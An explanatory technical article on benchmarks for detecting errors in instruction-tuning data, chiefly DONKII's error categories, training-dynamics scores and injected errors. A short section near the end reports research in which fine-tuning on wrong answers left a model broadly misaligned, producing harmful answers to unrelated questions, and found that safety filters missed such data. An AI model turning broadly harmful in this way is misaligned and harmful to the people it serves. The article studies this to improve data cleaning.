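# Building test sets for detecting errors in instruction-tuning data: injected errors and natural errors

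## What is being tested, and why marked errors are needed

In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a language model on pairs of a prompt and the output it should give. The tuned model can then follow many requests that were not in its training data. Instruction-tuning datasets contain mistakes, and annotation error detection uses a method, called a detector, to find the instances whose content is probably wrong so that people can check them. To test a detector, researchers need data with the bad instances already marked. They can damage good instances on purpose, which gives injected errors, or they can collect natural errors, which arose unintentionally while people or models were making a dataset.

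*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) is the first benchmark for testing error detectors on instruction-tuning data. One part has injected errors and two have natural errors, and each part comes from a public dataset.

### One instance and two ways of spoiling it

A training example, or instance, consists of a prompt and an output. The prompt contains an instruction and sometimes a separate input to which the instruction applies. The table shows a correct instance and two faulty versions of it.

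| Version | Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Calculate the average of these three numbers. | 10, 12, 15 | 12.33 |
| Bad output | Calculate the average of these three numbers. | 10, 12, 15 | 12.67 |
| Bad prompt | Calculate the average of these three numbers. | (empty) | 12.33 |

The wrong sum is a real error from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instances generated by OpenAI's model text-davinci-003, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues list it among their examples. They also count a request to average missing numbers as an error, because the model should ask for the numbers. The output in the last row was correct before the input went missing. A model trained on enough instances like this may learn to make up what the user left out.

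### Why people want detectors, and why detectors need marked errors

Nobody can read a modern instruction-tuning dataset in full. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) fine-tuned a model on 9.01 million instances from 17 public datasets. At one minute per instance, one person would need about 75 working years to read them. The team used the records as released and commissioned no new human annotation. Their automatic checks covered format, such as whether the markers around a model's reasoning come in pairs, and a check of that kind does not catch 12.67. Datasets of this scale are no longer unusual. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) compares the amount of data that developers now use after pre-training with the entire pre-training data of GPT-3.

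The number of errors in such a dataset is mostly a guess. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) reports that around 2% of the labels are wrong in several widely used language datasets, and sometimes more than 5%. At 2%, the Amazon mixture would contain about 180,000 bad instances. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports a far higher rate, about 42% of instances, in samples from two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas.

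A strong language model could read the whole dataset and report what looks wrong, but this would be expensive. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked frontier models to repair a deliberately damaged dataset but forbade them to go through it example by example, because of what that would cost across hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. The models had to write code and delegate bulk work to much smaller models. Even a language model that reads every example is a detector, so someone still has to test how well it finds errors.

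Suppose a detector flags 100 instances and a person confirms that 60 are errors. Its precision, the share of flagged instances that are errors, is 60%. Its recall, the share of all errors that it found, can't be calculated without knowing how many errors the dataset contains, which could be 80 or 80,000. Klie and colleagues point out that this total is generally unknown when people clean real data. They suggest that experts annotate a subset and estimate recall from it, but at an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 instances yields only about 20 errors. This is the practical reason for injecting errors or looking where errors are known to be common. To judge a detector, the test set must mark which instances are bad, but it doesn't need corrected versions of them.

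### Where the data comes from

The likely errors depend on how a dataset came into being, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues distinguish three origins.

Converted datasets, also called meta-datasets, are built from older language datasets. Someone writes a template, such as one that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a program fills it in with each record from the source. The instances that one template produces from one source dataset form a task. Because a mistake in the template or the conversion is repeated across instances, errors in converted data often affect a large share of a task. In one task, the labels are flipped, so two sentences about different stock indices are labeled as paraphrases. In another, the options are A to D, but the recorded answer is "1".

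Model-written datasets such as Alpaca contain different errors. The generating model writes requests that a text-only model cannot carry out, then answers them anyway. The input to one Alpaca prompt is only the words "Dataset of 500 people with the variable 'income'", yet the output states a mean income of $50,000. Other prompts ask for a summary of a web page but give only its address. Arithmetic errors and leftover fragments such as "No input required" are also common.

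People write the remaining kind of dataset, or adapt it from forums and wikis. None of Donkii's three parts comes from such a dataset, so the best guide to errors in human-written instructions is older work on label errors. Klie and colleagues describe simple mistakes, such as labelling the city of Durban as a person, and inconsistencies, such as labelling a football club as an organisation but a national team as a place. Many current datasets combine material from different origins. For example, several of the 17 datasets used for the Amazon model contain outputs generated by other models.

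Mishandling can also spoil good data. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that one stretch of fine-tuning was discarded because the data had been split incorrectly, and that the training set was then rebuilt.

### How training exposes a bad instance

The detectors that Donkii compares all use measurements from a training run. The researcher fine-tunes a model on the whole dataset, including the errors. At each epoch, or pass through the data, the researcher records the probability that the model gives to every token (a word or piece of a word) of every output in the dataset. Each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens in the same output.

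The idea comes from image classification. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, consider a photograph of a bird labelled "dog". Training on that photograph pushes the network towards "dog", while training on the correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird". The network can learn the wrong label only by memorising that photograph, so the label's score stays low for much of training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, applied a similar observation to text classifiers, scoring each example by the mean probability of its given label over all epochs. Examples with a low mean often proved to be labelling errors.

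Labels that are hard for a model to learn are often wrong, but not always. A correct label on a rare breed of dog is also hard to learn. The opposite failure, a wrong label that is easy to learn, seems to me just as likely in converted data. A mistake that runs consistently through an entire task may be as easy for the model to learn as a correct rule.

A classifier gives one label per instance, but an output has many tokens, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues had to decide how to combine the token probabilities. They define four scores, which should all be higher for more suspect instances. In these scores, $p_{e,l}$ is the probability of token $l$ at epoch $e$, $L$ is the number of tokens in the output, and $E$ is the number of epochs.

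Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, here averaged over epochs:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln p_{e,l}\right)$$

Average probability is the plain mean over every token at every epoch, with a minus sign so that improbable outputs score high:

$$P_\mu = -\frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e,\,l} p_{e,l}$$

Minimum probability keeps only the least likely token at each epoch:

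$$P_{\min} = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\min_{l}\, p_{e,l}$$

The area under the margin compares each recorded token with its strongest rival, the most probable other token at that position. If $r_{e,l}$ is the probability of that rival, the score is the average lead of the rival over the recorded token:

$$\mathrm{AUM} = \frac{1}{EL}\sum_{e,\,l}\left(r_{e,l} - p_{e,l}\right)$$

Pleiss and colleagues use logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and subtract in the opposite order, so in their version a low value indicates an error.

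Take the outputs "12.33" and "12.67", each split into three tokens, and suppose that two epochs of training, in a separate run for each version, give these invented probabilities:

| Output | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | $P_\mu$ | $P_{\min}$ | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 · . · 33 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | −0.70 | −0.50 | 1.55 |
| 12 · . · 67 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.06 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 | −0.56 | −0.08 | 2.77 |

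For the correct output, the mean probability is (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.60 in the first epoch and (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80 in the second, which average to 0.70. For the wrong output, the two means are 0.52 and 0.60, which average to 0.56. With the minus sign, the wrong output's score of −0.56 is higher than the correct output's −0.70, so the wrong output ranks as more suspect.

The gap of 0.14 comes entirely from the last token. In an output of 44 tokens, the same token would produce a gap of only about 0.01, so a single wrong figure in a long answer can easily go unnoticed in the average probability. Minimum probability still reflects the wrong figure, but it also falls when a correct answer contains an unusual name. None of the four scores includes the probability of the prompt, so a missing input affects them only if it makes the output harder to predict, as it would for "12.33"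 after a request with no numbers.

The number of epochs matters too, because each epoch gives one measurement per token. Weber-Genzel and colleagues trained for ten epochs and the Amazon team for three. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned model was at its best after about one and a half. Anyone who wants a ten-epoch average for such a dataset has to train for longer than the model needs.

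### Scorers, flaggers and the sets they face

All four of these methods are scorers, which rank instances by how suspicious they look. A flagger gives a yes or no for each instance. Turning a scorer into a flagger requires choosing a threshold. Pleiss and colleagues choose theirs with injected errors. They move some training images into a made-up class, which guarantees that the new labels are wrong, and use the scores of these images to set the threshold for the rest.

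Weber-Genzel and colleagues divide each dataset into a clean set of instances taken to be good, an error set of instances known to be bad, and an unlabelled set that nobody has checked. They train the model on all three but score the detector only on the clean and error sets. In the Alpaca part, the clean set has 173 instances, the error set 146, and the unlabelled set 48,425. Errors therefore make up nearly half of the scored instances, whatever their share of Alpaca as a whole, so a user cannot infer from a good score how many of the top suspects in the full dataset will be real errors.

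The result itself is average precision. Go down the ranking, note the precision at each true error, and take the mean. If $R$ is the number of errors and $n_i$ the rank of the $i$-th error, then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{n_i}$$

Suppose a scorer ranks five instances and places the only two errors first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first error, where the only instance so far is an error, and 0.5 at the second, where two of four are. Average precision is the mean of these, (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. It would be 1 with both errors at the top and (1/4 + 2/5) / 2, or about 0.33, with both at the bottom. Donkii uses scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, which weights each precision by the rise in recall and gives the same result when no scores tie.

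People usually estimate the average precision of a random ranking as the share of errors, which is 2/5, or 0.40, when two of five items are errors. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, worked through all ten possible rankings of this case and got a mean of 0.593. The difference falls below 0.01 once a collection has at least 600 items, but in smaller sets the usual estimate can mislead. With 13 errors among 35 instances, the estimate is 0.37 and the exact value is about 0.43, so a scorer that ranks no better than chance could appear to beat it by 0.06.

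Klie and colleagues use average precision because low precision wastes the checkers' time and low recall leaves errors in the data. They advise against the area under the ROC curve, another common summary of rankings, because when errors are rare, it makes detectors look better than they are.

### Three sources of marked errors

Klie and colleagues compared 18 detectors on nine labelled datasets, using three sources of marked errors. The simplest source is random corruption, in which they took datasets with trusted labels and replaced 5% of the labels with others picked at random. This works on any such dataset and gives full control over the number of errors, but unlike human mistakes, random errors do not depend on the item being labelled.

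Disagreement between annotators is another source of marked errors. Two people had labelled the parts of speech in 500 tweets, and Klie and colleagues marked a word as an error wherever the two labels differed. This marked 931 of the 7,876 words, though some of those may allow two readings.

The third source is manual correction, where people have corrected a dataset and both versions are available. Five of the nine datasets come from this source. The errors are natural, but the marks cover only the errors that the correctors noticed. In a set of film reviews, crowdworkers examined only the labels that a detector had picked, so any error the detector missed went unmarked.

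Random corruption and manual correction carry over to instruction tuning fairly directly, and Donkii uses a form of each. Disagreement between annotators carries over badly. If two annotators label the same word differently, the dataset's makers at least have a conflict to resolve, but two people who answer the same request will almost always write different text, and both answers may be good.

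## Deciding what counts as an error

Errors in labelled data have a fairly exact definition. Klie and colleagues call a label incorrect if only one label is true for the instance and the dataset gives a different one. They call an instance ambiguous if the context allows at least two labels. In "They were visiting relatives", the word "visiting" can be a verb or an adjective, so neither label is a mistake. Labels are inconsistent when annotators resolve such a choice differently in similar instances. In one news report, "Wimbledon" is labelled a location in the body text and "miscellaneous" in the headline, although both refer to the same Wimbledon champion. Klie and colleagues count incorrect and inconsistent labels as errors, but not ambiguity in itself.

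These terms work badly for generated text. An essay has no single correct version to compare it with. Nearly every open-ended prompt is ambiguous in this sense, so labeling prompts as ambiguous no longer identifies the difficult cases. Inconsistency is often harmless, since the poems in a dataset shouldn't all have the same style. The definitions still work where the output is really a label, as in converted tasks whose answers are "Yes" or "No".

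### Good and bad reasons for disagreement

Another approach is to look at why an annotator gave an answer. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, call a label an error if the annotator had no valid reason for it. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence makes the second true, false or neither, and explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation. For example, one text said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents. An annotator took it to support a price of $5, but rejected that explanation on second reading.

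By this rule, 129 of the 878 labels are errors. If a majority of the other three annotators decided instead, the count would nearly double to 236, with no change in the data. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same dataset to test whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or several individual ones.

Most disagreement about open-ended outputs has little to do with errors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people compared two responses to the same prompt. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In hand-checked samples of these disagreements, each of which could have more than one cause, response length played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, respectively, and errors in only 14% and 24%. A benchmark that treated every rejected response as an error would mostly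 test whether a detector shares the annotators' tastes.

### Donkii's six categories

Weber-Genzel and colleagues based Donkii's categories on the errors they found during annotation, and they say the list is not exhaustive. In the table, the formatting example comes from Super-Natural Instructions, a dataset converted from older datasets, and the other examples come from Alpaca.

| Category | Prompt | Output | Fault |
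|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | Find the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008. | The greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 8 is 2. | The output replaces 2008 with 8. |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | Calculate the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. | The sum is 34, and 34 / 5 = 6.4. | 34 / 5 is 6.8. |
| Noise | Write an essay about the benefits of public transportation. Input: "No input required." | An essay on the subject | The input contains a leftover fragment. |
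| Underspecified input | Sort these ten fruits into three categories. | Three groups of fruit | The prompt does not define the categories. |
| Model-modality mismatch | Make a word cloud about artificial intelligence. | A placeholder for a word cloud | A text-only model cannot draw one. |
| Formatting | Name an event that caused or enabled a sentence in a story. | "I decide togotothe tidepool" | Spaces are missing. |

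The categories include errors of very different severity. In the mean example, the method, the sum and the number of values are all correct, and only the division is wrong. In the greatest-common-factor example, even the final answer is right, because 2 is also the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008, so a program that checked only the final number would accept it.

The categories also overlap. The mean of 6.4 is both an incorrect output and a mathematical error, and an essay request with a stray fragment in the input may still have a good output. The categories are therefore more useful for sorting errors already found than for deciding whether an instance is an error. *Evian* (2026), which covers data combining images and text, defines its defect types as instructions for damaging good responses, so each type comes with a way to produce it.

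### The rules for hard cases

To decide which instances were errors, Donkii's annotators compared two at a time. They could answer that the first was better, that the second was better, that the two were the same, or that they didn't know. Four rules decide most of the hard cases:

- Annotators judge relative quality. If both versions are poor but one is clearly worse, the other still wins.
- They are lenient. If they are unsure whether something is an error, they call the two versions equal.
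- In the Alpaca part, they call a pair equal if their preference feels strongly subjective.
- They assume that the data will train a text-only model without tools, such as GPT-3 or Llama.

Comparing two versions of an instance is easier than deciding whether one is good enough, but the preferred version may still contain errors. Leniency keeps doubtful cases out of the error set, so a detector's score mainly reflects how well it finds clear errors. For Super-Natural Instructions, annotators compared two versions of a whole task. Under the guidelines, they also had to rate the versions as equal unless an error affected more than about 90% of the changed instances, so a mistake in half of them would not count.

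The results of Zhang and colleagues support the rule on subjective preferences. Three postdoctoral researchers and one master's student, all between 25 and 40, annotated Donkii. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that even this uniform group sometimes disagreed substantially about what an error is. The annotators settled such cases by discussion.

In the Alpaca part of Donkii, two versions also count as equal if they differ only in what they add to the dataset as a whole, for example because one is a rarer kind of arithmetic problem. Donkii therefore doesn't treat repetition or lack of variety as errors, and a method designed to find them would get no credit for doing so.

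Even factual questions can be misjudged, as the guidelines' own example shows. For the most popular song released in 2020, the guidelines accept "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and reject "The Box" by Roddy Ricch on the grounds that "The Box" came out in 2019. "Blinding Lights" came out in November 2019, so the same objection applies to it.

### Where the rules conflict

Under the guidelines, two versions are equal if they differ only in formatting, yet formatting is also one of the six error categories, with 64 errors in the Super-Natural Instructions part. The examples suggest that equal versions differ in layout, such as a list of synonyms separated by dashes in one and commas in the other, while formatting errors are corrupted text, such as "togotothe". The guidelines do not state this distinction, and anyone who reuses them should add it.

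The rules conflict more seriously over the prompt. Under one rule, annotators judge only the output, because nobody knows whether a poor prompt with a good output helps or harms training. It therefore makes no difference whether the number 18 appears in the instruction or in a separate input field. But other rules penalise an unclear instruction, a prompt that needs a tool or an image, and a question whose answer changes over time, such as the name of the current president. The rule on noise even uses an example in which the only difference is the word "NoInput" in the input field.

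A strict reading of the output-only rule would remove many of the 146 errors in the Alpaca part of the benchmark, including some that Donkii's four scores can reflect only indirectly. Of the 146, 13 have underspecified input, 29 involve tasks that require another modality or a tool, and 77 contain noise, which may be in the prompt or the output.

A more consistent rule would be to judge the output as a response to its prompt. Weber-Genzel and colleagues consider the request to sort fruit an error because the model should ask what the categories are. Zhang and colleagues treat underspecified prompts as a source of legitimate disagreement, because two responses can follow different valid readings, so by their standard the model could have chosen sensible categories itself. The actual output would still be bad, because it only cuts the list into three pieces in the order given. If the model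 had asked which categories the user wanted, the same prompt would belong to a good instance. A stray "No input required" beside a good essay would no longer count as an error, though people cleaning a dataset might still want to find it.

### How the definition depends on the model

One of the Alpaca prompts that give only a web address asks for a summary of a Wikipedia article. For a text-only model in 2023, this example was an error unless the output admitted that the model couldn't open the page. For an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a web browser over several steps, the prompt is an ordinary request. The recorded output is still bad, because it describes artificial intelligence in general, when an agent should have opened the article. The fault is now in the output instead of the prompt, and the correction is to call a tool.

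The right output for a question can depend on which tools are available. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether a model calls a tool, asks a follow-up question, says that it can't answer, or answers directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always made up. The model should call a suitable tool if one is available and the user has supplied the necessary details, and it should say that it can't answer if no suitable tool is available. To create cases that need a follow-up question, the researchers remove a required detail from a good request. The result resembles Donkii's underspecified input, but here it is deliberate training data with the right output attached. When the researchers added the *When2Call* data to the fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter model, the rate at which it called tools it had not been offered fell from 16% to 4.3%.

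Whether a missing tool call is an error depends on whether the available tools can satisfy the request, so a simple filter cannot decide it. *TOUCAN*, by Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), is a dataset of 1.5 million tool-use records. Its main filter discards any record without a tool call, but for requests that the available tools cannot satisfy, the researchers reverse the filter and keep only records without one. A detector given the conversation but not the list of tools cannot determine which rule applies.

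With agent data, test-set builders must also decide where an error is. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a model to label at most two important turns in each record with the correct kind of action. They define a failure as calling a tool when another action was right, or answering directly when a tool call was right. This definition excludes unnecessary follow-up questions, although a user might consider them mistakes. A test set for such data would have to mark individual turns, because one bad decision can spoil the turns that follow.

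What the model already knows also matters. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 16,000 correct facts, half of which it already knew. Its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. Without the unfamiliar facts, accuracy stayed stable. With 15,000 examples from Alpaca, it fell by 7.4 points.

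Calling those correct outputs errors would be a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 without removing any data, by keeping the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy. But unfamiliar facts probably receive low probabilities early in training, so the scores from the previous section may rank them as suspect. In a test set for annotation errors, those are false alarms. Finding whatever harms a particular model requires a different test set, which would have to be rebuilt for each model.

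### Toxicity and safety

Weber-Genzel and colleagues left out toxicity, hallucination and safety because they thought these subjects needed specialised work. Hallucination is not entirely excluded, since they justify the category of underspecified input partly by the danger that a model will hallucinate the missing information. But none of the six categories covers a fluent and accurate answer to a request for help with a crime. If such an instance were in the clean set, a detector would lose points for flagging it. A good score on Donkii is therefore no evidence that a detector can find unsafe training data.

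*DATE-LM*, by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), tests this separately. It mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. The methods it compares are also given separate examples of unsafe data. Most of them estimate which training instances make a model more likely to behave unsafely. These influence-based methods do much worse on a harder version that adds safe refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. Donkii's detectors are given no examples of what to look for, so the two benchmarks test different abilities.

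Factual errors can become a safety problem. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then asked it unrelated questions to see whether it had become misaligned, meaning broadly inclined to harmful behaviour. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. The effect grew with how strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found instead that subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, so how wrong an answer looks does not reliably predict its effect.

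Filters for harmful content miss this kind of data. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the model on individual false facts, such as a changed outcome of a news event. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets. The same classifier and a second filter each caught between 76% and 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A detector of factual errors might find what the filters miss. Donkii can test part of that ability, but its Alpaca part has only 14 errors in the facts and mathematics category, and average precision gives a miscalculated mean the same weight as dangerous medical advice.

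## Injecting errors by fixed rules: emptied, truncated, swapped and weaker outputs

P3-Donkii, the part of Donkii with injected errors, starts from the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), a converted dataset. Researchers and open-source contributors wrote P3's templates in a tool called promptsource. Weber-Genzel and colleagues injected errors because P3 is too large to annotate fully by hand and injection gave them complete control over the number and types of errors.

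### From real errors to rules

The rules are based mostly on errors that were already in P3. To find these errors, the researchers computed the mean and median perplexity of each task's instances. The two can rank tasks very differently. If 3 of 100 instances have a perplexity of 1,000 and the rest have a perplexity of 2, the mean is about 32 and the median is 2. A few extreme instances can therefore raise a task's mean, while its median rises only when about half its instances or more have high perplexity.

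They then read the highest-scoring instances of the 20 highest-scoring tasks and found three problems. Some outputs were empty when they should not have been. Others contained severe spelling or factual errors. Preprocessing had also cut off some prompts, removing essential text such as the passage a question was about.

To repair the data, the researchers then rebuilt from scratch the parts that had empty outputs and checked that the new outputs contained text. They also removed tasks with many poor outputs and discarded instances that exceeded the maximum length, so that nothing would be cut off again.

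Finally, they put errors back in. For each of four types, they picked five tasks at random and damaged them by a fixed rule:

| Type | Rule | Damaged field | Natural fault it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied output | Delete the output of every instance | Output | A template that produces no output |
| Weaker output | With probability 0.5, replace the output with one from Llama-7B | Output | Misspelled or factually wrong outputs |
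| Truncated prompt | With probability 0.5, cut the prompt to half its length | Prompt | Context lost in preprocessing |
| Swapped output | With probability 0.5, use the output of another instance | Output | Outputs attached to the wrong prompts |

Swapping is the only rule that does not come from the 20 tasks. Weber-Genzel and colleagues adopted it because it is common in research on error detection.

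### How many errors of each type

The finished set has 12,237 errors and 12,237 clean instances, all from 20 of the 417 tasks. The unlabelled set holds another 399,472 instances from the remaining 397 tasks. Weber-Genzel and colleagues give separate totals for output errors and prompt errors, but not for each rule. The missing numbers can be estimated. The undamaged tasks have about 1,006 instances each, so suppose that the damaged ones have 1,000:

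| Type | Expected errors | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied output | 5,000 | – |
| Weaker output | 2,500 | – |
| Swapped output | 2,500 | – |
| All output errors | 10,000 | 9,777 |
| Truncated prompt | 2,500 | 2,460 |
| Total | 12,500 | 12,237 |

The estimates are close to the reported totals. They imply that about 4,900 of the errors are emptied outputs, which is about half of the output errors and 40% of all the errors in the set.

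The clean set probably contains the original version of each damaged instance, because the two sets are exactly equal in size. If it were instead the undamaged half of each task, it would have only about 7,500 instances, since the emptied tasks would contribute nothing. All three sets go into training, so the model would be trained on both versions of the same instance, which affects how visible the errors are. The paper does not state outright that the clean set contains the originals, so anyone who reuses the data should confirm this in the released code.

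### Emptied outputs

One line of code can find empty outputs. By the estimate above, a rule that puts empty outputs first and ranks everything else at random would reach an average precision of about 0.78 on all of P3-Donkii, compared with 0.50 for a random ranking. The best of Donkii's own detectors reaches 0.84. Removing the emptied outputs before scoring would better show whether a detector can find errors that a simple rule misses.

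Empty outputs in a real task are harder to catch for detectors that rely on training, because a model can learn to produce them. Weber-Genzel and colleagues demonstrate this with T0, a published model trained on P3. One template asks whether two questions have the same meaning, and its output in the training data was always empty. When given a prompt in that form, T0 always returned an empty answer. By the end of such training, the model assigns the empty output a high probability, so it no longer stands out as an error.

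P3-Donkii probably doesn't reproduce this situation, because its training data also includes the original outputs. If a prompt appears once with the output "Yes" and once with no output, the model might learn to assign a probability of 0.5 to "Yes" and 0.5 to stopping immediately. The formulas need at least one token, so an empty output can only get a score if the end marker counts as one. The empty output then has an average probability of 0.5, while the clean output averages about 0.75, because its two tokens are "Yes" at 0.5 and the end marker at nearly 1. Average probability correctly ranks the empty output as more suspect, but only because that output is shorter. Minimum probability cannot separate the two, because the least likely token has a probability of 0.5 in both.

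Without the clean copy, the probability of the empty output would approach 1, and average probability would rank it among the least suspect instances. A good score on the emptied outputs in P3-Donkii is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find a task emptied by accident.

A detector based on training has a better chance of catching an isolated empty output than a task whose outputs are all empty. Alpaca, for example, contains a request for a flow chart of how a web browser works, with an empty output, and the surrounding instances don't train the model to produce one. A more informative test set would include some tasks with every output emptied and no clean copies in the training data, as well as single emptied outputs elsewhere.

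### Swapped outputs

A swapped output is usually a good output for some other prompt. It has no spelling mistakes and may have a typical length, so checking the output alone will not catch it. The detector has to relate the output to the prompt, as Donkii's four scores do indirectly.

Swapping outputs between instances does not always create an error. Suppose a task has 1,000 instances, half answered "Yes" and half "No", and a program gives 500 randomly chosen instances the output of another instance in the task. About half of the new outputs will match the old ones, so around 250 instances will be marked as errors although they are still correct.

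A detector that finds every real error would lose points for this. Suppose that the clean set has 500 instances. The detector ranks the 250 changed outputs first, with a precision of 1 at each. It has no way to separate the 250 unchanged outputs from the 500 clean instances, so these end up in random order. Precision then falls from 1 towards 0.5, and its average over the 250 unchanged outputs is about 0.64. Average precision is

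$$\frac{250 \times 1 + 250 \times 0.64}{500} \approx 0.82$$

A score of 0.82 would look like room for improvement, though no honest detector could do better.

For other tasks, let $f_k$ be the share of instances whose output is answer $k$. An instance has answer $k$ with probability $f_k$, and so does the instance that supplies the new output. The chance that the swap changes nothing is therefore

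$$c = \sum_k f_k^2$$

This ignores the fact that an instance cannot supply its own replacement, which hardly matters in a task of 1,000. If the clean set is as large as the error set, the expected average precision of a perfect detector is approximately

$$\mathrm{AP}_{\max} = (1-c) + \frac{c(1-c)}{(1+c)^2}\ln\frac{2}{1-c} + \frac{c^2}{1+c}$$

The first term comes from the real errors at the top of the ranking, and the other two from the false ones further down.

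| Answers in the task | Chance of no change | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All different | about 0 | 1.00 |
| Four, equally common | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Two, equally common | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Two, split 90% to 10% | 0.82 | 0.66 |

If all five swapped tasks in P3-Donkii were balanced yes/no tasks, about 1,200 of the instances marked as errors, a tenth of the error set, would be correct. The actual number depends on which tasks the researchers drew. It also depends on whether they swapped outputs only within a task, which they don't specify. Swaps between tasks would rarely leave an output unchanged but would be much easier to detect. For example, a list of the task's usual answers is enough to detect a film review sentence given as the answer to a yes/no question.

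#### Avoiding unchanged outputs

One remedy is to ensure that the replacement always differs from the original, as Klie and colleagues do for classification labels. Pleiss and colleagues go further by using a made-up class, so no replacement can be right by accident.

Forcing answers to change has side effects when a task has few possible answers. In a balanced yes/no task, reversing 500 of 1,000 answers leaves 500 right and 500 wrong. If no clean copies are added, a model cannot learn which half follows the real rule. Klie and colleagues avoid this by changing only 5% of the labels.

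Reversing answers at random in a skewed task can also make the errors easy to detect from the answers alone. Suppose 90% of 1,000 answers are "Yes" and the program reverses 500 of them at random. About 450 of the damaged answers are now "No", compared with about 50 of the undamaged ones. A detector that flags every "No" would find 90% of the errors with 90% precision.

It is usually better to keep the random swap, compare each new output with the old one, and mark only the changed outputs as errors. The unchanged instances can go into the clean set. In the balanced task, this leaves 250 real errors in 1,000 instances, and the model can still learn the rule from the other 750. In the skewed task, only about 90 swaps change the output, and 45 of these errors have the output "No", as do 50 clean instances. The shortcut of flagging every "No" is weaker than before, but it would still be right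 nearly half the time.

The comparison between the original and swapped outputs should ignore capitalization and spacing, so that replacing "Yes" with "yes" does not count as a change. Comparing the text is not enough for open-ended prompts. If a prompt asks for a short poem about autumn, a poem from another instance may be a good answer even though every word is different. Someone has to read these cases, or the test set should leave such tasks out.

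#### How random swaps differ from human mistakes

Klie and colleagues note that randomly injected errors are often easy to spot because they lack the patterns of human mistakes. For example, annotators confuse sports teams with places because teams are often named after their city or country, but a random replacement is just as likely to label a team as a person. A program could imitate human mistakes more closely by drawing replacements from pairs of answers that people are known to confuse, but this requires a record of real confusions.

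Errors in converted data can also be more regular than random swaps, as in the tasks with flipped labels. A model can learn a consistent reversal, but it cannot predict which examples were altered at random. The emptied outputs are the only errors of this regular kind in P3-Donkii, and the clean copies probably disrupt even that pattern.

The share of damaged instances should also vary. Weber-Genzel and colleagues use a probability of 0.5 for three of their rules. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) mixes clean and damaged data in different proportions to find where a model's behaviour starts to degrade. A detector could be tested the same way, for example with 5%, 20% and 50% of a task's instances damaged. If its score drops sharply at 50%, the detector probably depends on the model learning the correct rule from an undamaged majority.

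### Truncated prompts

Truncation is the only one of the four rules that leaves the output unchanged, so a detector that looks only at the output cannot find the error. Donkii's scores can reflect the truncated prompt only through the output's probability, while a language model given the prompt may detect that it ends too early.

Whether an output still fits after its prompt is cut in half depends on the template. The template for which T0 learned to produce empty outputs gives two questions and then asks whether they have the same meaning. Half of that prompt is little more than the first question, so "Yes" is no longer a sensible output. If a template starts with "Summarise this article", the instruction survives and only the end of the article is lost. News articles usually put the main facts first, so the recorded summary may still fit. The first half of a film review is often enough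 to tell whether the critic liked the film.

Examples are therefore labeled "error" only because the program cut their prompts. If a share $c$ of the truncated prompts still support their outputs, the average precision of a perfect detector has the same limit as with swaps. If 25% of the truncated prompts are still answerable, it cannot be expected to exceed about 0.92.

Damage to a prompt is hard to detect from token probabilities when the answer is predictable. If 90% of the instances in a task have the output "No", a model that sees only half the prompt can still give "No" a probability of about 0.9. The damage then barely changes the score, however the token probabilities are combined.

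The rule also leaves obvious traces. Many of the cut prompts will end in the middle of a sentence or word. All instances of a task share a template, so a program can also look for prompts that lack the template's closing words.

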